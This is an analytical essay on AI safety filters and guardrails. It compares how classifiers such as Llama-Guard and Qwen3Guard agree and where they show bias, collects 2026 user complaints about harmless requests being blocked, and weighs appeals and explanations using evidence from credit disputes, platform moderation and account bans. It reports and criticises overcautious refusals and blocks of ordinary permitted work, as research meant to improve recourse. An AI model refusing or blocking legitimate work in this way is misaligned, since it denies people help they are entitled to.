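*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) suggests that filters differ a good deal, which matters because switching products helps less the more they share mistakes. The study compared seven systems on hundreds of thousands of sentences from the public web. Four were filters that developers use to clean training data. The other three were guardrail models, which check prompts and answers: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge. A company could run any of these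 three as an outside classifier.

The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60. Llama-Guard agreed less with both, scoring 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. If two filters each flagged 5% of sentences, a kappa of 0.6 would mean that each flagged about 62% of the sentences the other did, and a kappa of 0.3 would mean about a third.

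The guardrails also differed in how much they flagged and why. Of 257,210 sentences that none of the training-data filters had flagged, the strictest guardrail flagged 10,800 (4.2%) as unsafe and the most lenient flagged 3,921 (1.5%). Over two-thirds of Llama-Guard's flags on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's flags concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups, while Qwen3Guard flagged sentences most often for non-violent illegal acts and political sensitivity. The category given as the reason for a refusal therefore depends partly on which vendor's list of harms the deployer uses.

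Being able to choose between services helps a little, because a sentence that one guardrail flags has a fair chance of passing another. But a legitimate request that must pass several filters in a row is more likely to be blocked, since each filter adds its own mistakes.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. This is not an error rate for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed and asked whether to remove text from training data, not whether to answer a request. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions. One sentence they wanted to keep described how doctors examine a wart. Qwen3Guard had labelled it controversial, a middle category that the study counted as unsafe.

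People disagree about such cases even when they apply the same written rule. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human moderators' decisions on posts from Bluesky, a social network. The official moderators and two of the researchers agreed with one another on whether a post was rude 83% to 92% of the time. A filter's false-positive rate can therefore depend on whose judgement counts as correct.

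In the same study, researchers asked seven language models to decide whether posts were rude, intolerant or threatening. Content filters run by the models' hosts blocked some of the inputs, even though the researchers were sending harmful text for a legitimate purpose.

| Host and model | Rude test | Intolerant test | Threat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, GPT-5 | 136 | 130 | 255 |
| Microsoft Azure, GPT-4o | 138 | 135 | 324 |
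| Microsoft Azure, Grok 4 | 138 | 134 | 279 |
| Google, Gemini | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These are counts of blocks among 3,306 posts. Many of the blocked posts probably were hateful or violent, so the filters may have classified them correctly. But every request was legitimate, because the researchers wanted to identify abuse, not produce it. Chou and colleagues got around the blocks by counting each one as a sign that the post broke the rules. That workaround wouldn't help a forensic engineer who needs an accident report.

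The table doesn't show that Google's filter is better. The two hosts may have used different settings, and a filter that blocks almost nothing will also miss more harmful content.

### Whose requests the filters block

Stranisci and colleagues also compared how often the guardrails flagged sentences about different groups.

| Sentences that mention | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
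| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The percentages are high because the sample contained only sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, so they don't measure how often these guardrails would block ordinary prompts about women or transgender people.

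The selection also makes the gaps hard to interpret. One of the training-data filters, a list of sexual words, flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America, many of which may have come from pornographic or advertising pages. The guardrails could have been reacting to the sexual content and not to the region. A cleaner test would change only the group a sentence mentions and see whether the verdict changes.

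Still, the gaps for women and transgender people run in the same direction in all three guardrails, even though organisations on different continents built them using different lists of harms. Similarly, Dai and colleagues cite audits in which moderation systems were more likely to wrongly flag text about identity groups. Stranisci and colleagues cite work on dialect showing that harmful-speech detectors misread slurs that queer speakers have reclaimed, and do worst on texts by the communities they are supposed to protect.

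A plausible cause is that classifiers learn to associate certain words with harm, and some people can't avoid those words. The benefits applicant had to mention a threat to kill her because it was the reason she needed housing. A refugee describing torture or a nurse asking about overdoses would have the same difficulty.

Such uneven errors strengthen the case for individual recourse. If a classifier blocks half of a teacher's requests, the teacher can't wait for the next audit, and may belong to a group the auditor never thought to test.

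### The complaints of 2026

Complaints can reveal groups and subjects that testers overlook. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and that month Claude Code users filed more than 30 reports about harmless content that the classifier had flagged as a violation. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* lists Russian prompts, cybersecurity teaching material and work on the structure of biological molecules among the examples. Some users also reported that exemptions Anthropic had approved for them had no effect.

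Customers of Cursor, a coding tool that offers other companies' models, encountered the same classifier. In the forum thread *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a user reported blocks on requests as simple as changing a setting from true to false. Coding tools typically send the surrounding files along with the request, so the classifier may have reacted to something in those files rather than to the instruction, but the user had no way to tell.

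A reply on Cursor's behalf in *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* said that Cursor was passing on Anthropic's error unchanged, that the new model had noticeably stricter filters, and that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code. This is better evidence than a single complaint, because a deployer sees many users' errors. But Cursor gave no numbers, and it had an interest in showing that the fault wasn't its own.

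The evidence on Google's Gemini is weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that an update in late August made the app refuse fiction and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. Some developers reported that answers disappeared halfway through even with the adjustable filters off. According to the article, the app's rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews after the update, though this could have other causes. The site is a campaigning blog, and it gives two dates, a month apart, for one of its main sources.

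Nobody can calculate an error rate from thirty reports without knowing how many people used the product and how many of those wrongly blocked reported it. Thirty reports in a month could cover every mistake by a filter that wrongly blocks one request a day, or one in 5,000 of the mistakes by a filter that wrongly blocks 5,000 a day. Complaints are more useful for showing that something changed and what kind of work it affected.

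### Blocks that nobody notices

Silent blocks almost never show up in complaints, and tests by outsiders are little better at detecting them. The tester found the 43 blocks in the exam test because Claude Code displayed an error mentioning the usage policy. If the system had weakened its answers instead, the tester would have seen some wrong answers and could have blamed the model.

Company logs record every intervention, but not whether the user was aware of it. Users may notice that a product has got worse without knowing why. Earlier in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), developers complained that Claude Code's performance had declined after Anthropic quietly changed the tool. Users can find it hard to distinguish such a change from a filter that weakens answers.

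A deployer could measure how often silent blocks go unnoticed, because it holds the log and writes the message on the screen. The pharmacist's software firm could pick a random sample of blocked requests, contact the senders the same day and ask what they thought had happened. It could also show a proper notice to half of its blocked users and "Something went wrong" to the rest, then compare how many in each group rephrased the question, reported a mistake or gave up. Without a test like these, the firm can't tell whether a month with no complaints means the filter made no mistakes or the pharmacists blamed the network.

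## Whether reasons and appeals correct mistakes

Credit bureaus and social media platforms have handled complaints long enough to have records of how often complaining works. Much of the evidence has to come from lending and social media because the closest published figures for AI products cover banned accounts, which differ from blocked prompts in several ways.

### Disputes over credit reports

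The best test of the credit dispute procedure is a 2012 FTC study. The FTC chose 1,001 people to match the general public, whereas most data on disputes come from people who were already unhappy enough to complain. Each participant reviewed their credit reports with a study associate, who helped them identify and correct possible errors. Participants disputed these errors through the ordinary legal procedure, and the company that develops FICO credit scores then recalculated their scores.

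| What happened | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found an error that might affect their credit score | 1 in 4 |
| Had an error corrected after disputing it | 1 in 5 |
| Saw their score change | Slightly more than 1 in 10 |
| Saw a score change by more than 25 points | About 1 in 20 |
| Saw a score change by more than 100 points | 1 in 250 |

Four out of five people who filed a dispute got some change to their report. That is a high success rate, but unlike the pharmacist, these people had seen their files and had someone to help them.

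In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up on 121 participants who still had an unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right. The other 84 still believed that something in their report was wrong, and half of them planned to give up the dispute. Corrections tended to last, with deleted information reappearing in only two cases, about 1% of the people whose reports had changed.

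More recent figures come from complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to the three big bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Most of these people say they have already tried to fix the problem with the bureau, so their cases are probably harder than average. The share of complaints that ended in relief, usually a change to the report, has varied widely. ABA Banking Journal (2022) reports that the rate for the three bureaus together fell from 25% in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021. ProPublica (2026) found that Experian's rate fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to under 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began falling in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October.

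People had the same basic right to dispute errors throughout these years, so that right can't explain the swings. ProPublica points to the CFPB's retreat from enforcement in 2025. Just before that retreat, Equifax had signed a legally binding agreement with the CFPB to improve its dispute process, and its rate did not fall in the same way. However, the agreement didn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB. The bureaus' explanation is that many complaints are illegitimate, including large numbers from firms that charge customers to challenge negative but accurate entries.

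The CFPB also blames misuse of its complaint system and says the bureaus have applied different definitions of relief. According to the CFPB, the bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. This is consistent with ProPublica's findings, because the total number of complaints also grew and two bureaus can grant relief less often while the third grants more. But the different definitions make comparisons between bureaus less reliable.

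Staffing may matter as much as enforcement. According to ProPublica, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021. If each worked 250 eight-hour days, they would have had about 32 seconds per item. Software may have dealt with many of the items, and TransUnion says it has since added staff. Still, the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that the bureaus had sent some replies more than 1,000 times each, in identical or nearly identical form. In the latest months it covered, all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to respond.

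One of ProPublica's cases shows that reasons can achieve little without a proper review. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. Her score fell by about 85 points. She knew exactly what was wrong and had a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she didn't owe the money. After her fourth attempt to correct the report, TransUnion told her by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three credit bureaus in January 2026, almost a year after she first tried to fix the error.

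### Appeals to platforms and outside bodies

Social media users who complain have a fair chance of success. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Act began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the figures that the largest services reported for the second half of 2025. The services reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome.

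Reversal rates vary widely around this average. TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of the complaints it resolved, YouTube in 10% and the shopping site SHEIN in 94%. A marketplace may remove a listing until the seller supplies a missing document and then count its return as a reversal, so SHEIN's rate does not show that its moderators are nearly always mistaken. A low rate is also hard to interpret, since it could mean accurate moderation or careless review of complaints.

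Appeals also attract abuse. In the same six months, YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. An AI company that offered free appeals would probably face the same problem, especially from people probing its filter.

Very few users take their complaint to an outside dispute body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. Of those decided, 85% went against the platform.

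That figure overstates how often reviewers found a mistake, because dispute bodies often rule for the user without seeing the post. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how common such rulings are. The centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms, and made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026.

| Decision | Number | Share |
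|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Ruled for the user because the platform didn't send the content | 7,378 | 72% |

Where the centre could look at the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. That figure includes complaints about posts the platform had left up. For posts the platform had removed, which are closer to blocked prompts, the rate was 52%. The centre reviewed only 18 removals under rules on suicide and self-harm, the category applied to the pharmacist's request, and reversed ten of them.

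Disputes over account suspensions fared worst. Users submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the centre received enough material to review fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, and sometimes sent only the text of the user's profile. YouTube told Courthouse News that it would not hand over user data without an agreement that protected users' privacy. Reviews of AI blocks would face both problems, because the text may be gone or too private to share.

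Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either, because the outside bodies' decisions are not binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. Users got what they asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok and 53% against LinkedIn, but in less than 7% against Meta's platforms. Facebook and Instagram accounted for about four-fifths of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, which says it still doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

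At the start of a dispute, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Its most encouraging figure is that platforms corrected their decision at this stage, without a ruling, in 36% of completed cases. The share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. Some platforms may want to avoid further work, but we would also expect this result if many mistakes come from missing context, as the pharmacist's did.

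### What explanations change

An appeal can change the company's decision, while an explanation mainly changes what the user does next. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators run thousands of discussion communities. Some moderators explain why they removed a post, and others don't. Because Reddit doesn't automatically notify the post's author, many removals resemble silent blocks.

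*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 people a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. People who hadn't received a notice made up their own theories about how moderation worked, which made them more resentful. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. Moderators who give explanations may also make better decisions, which may explain part of this difference.

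Explanations also seem to affect behaviour. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got explanations were less likely to have a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. This is good news for AI companies, which could hardly afford to have people write a message for each block. The University of Florida describes a study in which removals led to fewer later violations and better posts, especially when moderators gave a reason or pointed to the rules.

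Other people can learn from an explanation too. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) covers 85.5 million posts in two large Reddit communities and finds that users who saw explanations addressed to someone else went on to post more. Other users don't see when a prompt is blocked, so an AI company would have to publish examples of wrongly blocked requests to get a similar benefit.

More explanation isn't always better. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) tracked what users did after 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. Longer explanations reduced resistance in routine cases but could backfire after serious violations. The study counted users as complying if they neither sharply cut back their posting nor had an unusually high share of later posts removed. Users complied most often after messages from bots, and were most likely to withdraw after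 messages from accounts that spoke for a whole team of moderators.

These are correlations, and only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstance that Zhou and colleagues tested remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Later removals are also an ambiguous measure of success. Zhou and colleagues point out about earlier research that people who stay active after an explanation may have accepted the rule or learned to get around it. Measuring success from a safety filter's logs would have the same flaw, because an attacker's rewording that got past the filter would count as a success.

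The Reddit studies also don't measure whether explanations correct moderators' mistakes. An explanation helps a user follow the rule next time if the post was rightly removed, but the user may learn to avoid a harmless subject if the removal was a mistake. The pharmacist might stop asking the assistant about overdoses, and the firm could take the drop in blocks as an improvement.

Appeals may not make people feel better about the company. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment in which people contested social media moderation decisions through different kinds of appeal. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. Many participants also used their appeals to question the goals of moderation,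 the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system.

This result weakens the claim that appeals build trust. Vaccaro and colleagues measured users' perceptions, so the result doesn't show that appeals fail to correct errors. Users could be annoyed at having to appeal even if the company reversed every mistaken block.

### Banned accounts at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes half-yearly figures on its bans of its own users, which involve no separate vendor. Between January and June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). About 11% of appeals therefore succeeded, compared with about 3% in the same months of 2025, when it received 35,000 appeals and reversed 1,000 bans (Anthropic, 2025).

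| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

The last two columns don't show the error rate, because only about 3.5% of the bans in the latest period led to an appeal and nobody knows how many of the rest were mistakes. If every mistaken ban had led to a successful appeal, the error rate would be 0.4%. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it would be almost 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably well below 11%, because people who open fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. But some honest users give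 up without appealing, and Anthropic's reviewers may uphold some bans that an outsider would reverse.

The success rate of appeals can also rise without any change in accuracy. Suppose 100 banned users appeal, and the ten who were banned by mistake win. If the company starts giving clearer reasons, and 50 of the users who deserved their bans decide not to appeal, the success rate doubles to 20% even though the number of mistakes is the same.

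The jump in 2026 is therefore hard to interpret. Bans rose almost eightfold in six months, and Anthropic may have made more mistakes as a result. Its reviewers may also have become more willing to reverse bans, or the mix of banned accounts may have changed. The published totals aren't broken down by reason, and the earlier and later ones may not cover the same kinds of bans. Anthropic (2025) described the first figures in the table as bans for breaking its usage policy, but by January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use its products.

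The figures show that Anthropic made or accepted at least 42,000 corrections in half a year because users asked, restoring access for people who would otherwise have stayed locked out. But they are weak evidence of how an appeal against a blocked prompt would go. A banned user knows that something has happened, can identify the account and can appeal to the company that made the decision. The reviewer may be able to look at past conversations. The pharmacist has only one blocked question, sees no sign of a filter and has no account with the vendor.

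Comparable figures from other AI companies are hard to find. OpenAI's guidance for developers describes how it blocks individual users of other companies' products but doesn't give numbers for blocks, appeals or reversals. Since OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, its reversal rate for those blocks may be zero. If the freelancer's flag came from OpenAI, her identifier would stay blocked even if she got a full explanation and proved the flag wrong.

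Organisations get more protection under the same guidance. When a company's traffic repeatedly scores as high-risk, OpenAI sends a warning email and cuts off access to GPT-5 only if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. The company can use that time to find the cause. OpenAI can also send warnings about an individual identifier to the deployer's support staff, so the maker of the freelancer's writing tool could pass them on to her. But the guidance doesn't guarantee her a week to respond. OpenAI also tells deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

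### How users respond to AI refusals

Users of AI products often can't find out how to appeal. Researchers at the University of Chicago studied the published policies of 14 popular generative AI tools and more than 1,000 Reddit posts about how those tools moderate content. Most companies explained what they prohibited, though often across several pages of terms, FAQs and support articles. Few said exactly how to report a problem or appeal. The Reddit users generally thought the tools were good at stopping obviously malicious requests, but complained that identical requests got different results, that explanations were generic, and that appeals, where they existed, could be very slow.

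The study can't show how common these problems are, but it describes a harm that counting blocks doesn't measure. One user was "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and had stopped using the tool. Fiction writers had trouble with violence in historical and fantasy stories, much as the forensic engineers did with forklift accidents. The researchers recommend useful feedback on each decision and, where possible, a warning instead of a block.

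*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), a study of how people rate refusals, supports the idea of warnings. Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. A classifier sorted the answers by whether the model had refused and why.

| Type of answer | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% |
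| Answer that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task | 38% |
| Refusal because the model lacked the ability or information | 16% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% |

Even ordinary answers won only 36% of the time, because much of the rest were ties. Users hardly minded an ethical warning if it came with the answer, but ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers.

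Refusals did somewhat better when they were detailed and addressed the subject of the prompt, and when the request was clearly sensitive. This suggests that people would prefer a message about self-harm and drug doses to "Something went wrong", but it is weak evidence for giving reasons. Pasch did not assign the wording at random, and a longer refusal may be popular because it suggests an alternative. The refusals also came from the models, not from separate filters. People comparing two chatbots may not have needed the answer, so we can't tell from their votes whether a better explanation helped anyone get it.

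Research on deleted comments is consistent with Pasch's result on wording. The Social Science Research Council summarises a study that varied the type of comment, whether a person or an algorithm deleted it, and how detailed the explanation was. It advises moderators to say specifically why they removed something. A randomised test like the one proposed above for the pharmacist's software firm could show whether that advice also holds for AI filters.

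### How long users can wait

A correction helps the user most if it arrives before they need the answer. The table shows which step contributed most to correcting mistakes in each setting and how long that step took. The times for AI products are estimates for the invented cases.

| Setting | Step that helped most | Time it took | How long the person could wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit report error | Review, after the person had seen the file | A month or more | Often weeks, sometimes less if a house purchase depends on it |
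| Removed post, outside dispute body | Review, if the platform supplied the post and accepted the result | 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe | Days for a post about current events, longer for a photograph |
| Removed post on Reddit | A reason, so the user could avoid another removal | Available as soon as the moderator acts | The user can usually post again the same day |
| Banned Anthropic account | Review | Not published | Days, if the person's work depends on it |
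| Pharmacist's blocked question | Notice and a category reason | Seconds | Minutes |
| Freelancer's account flag | Remedy, if the provider can remove the flag | Unknown | Weeks, with a growing loss of income |

An appeal would come too late for the pharmacist even if it took one day instead of 65, but a notice that names the category doesn't require a reviewer.

A late remedy can still work if the company or public body can undo the loss. The benefits applicant missed her deadline because a filter blocked her form. If the city reviewed the block a month later, it could treat the application as on time and pay her from the original date. She would have gone without the money in the meantime, which is a serious hardship for someone who has just left home, but she wouldn't lose the benefit. The city would need a record of when she applied and the power to waive the deadline, but it wouldn't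 need to know which words had triggered the filter.

A slow review can help most with account flags, because the harm continues until someone removes the flag. Even after 65 days, the freelancer would benefit from getting her writing tool back, though she might already have lost the client. She could shorten the wait by sending her evidence with her first complaint, as users do at User Rights. But the review can help her only if the model provider builds a way to unblock her.
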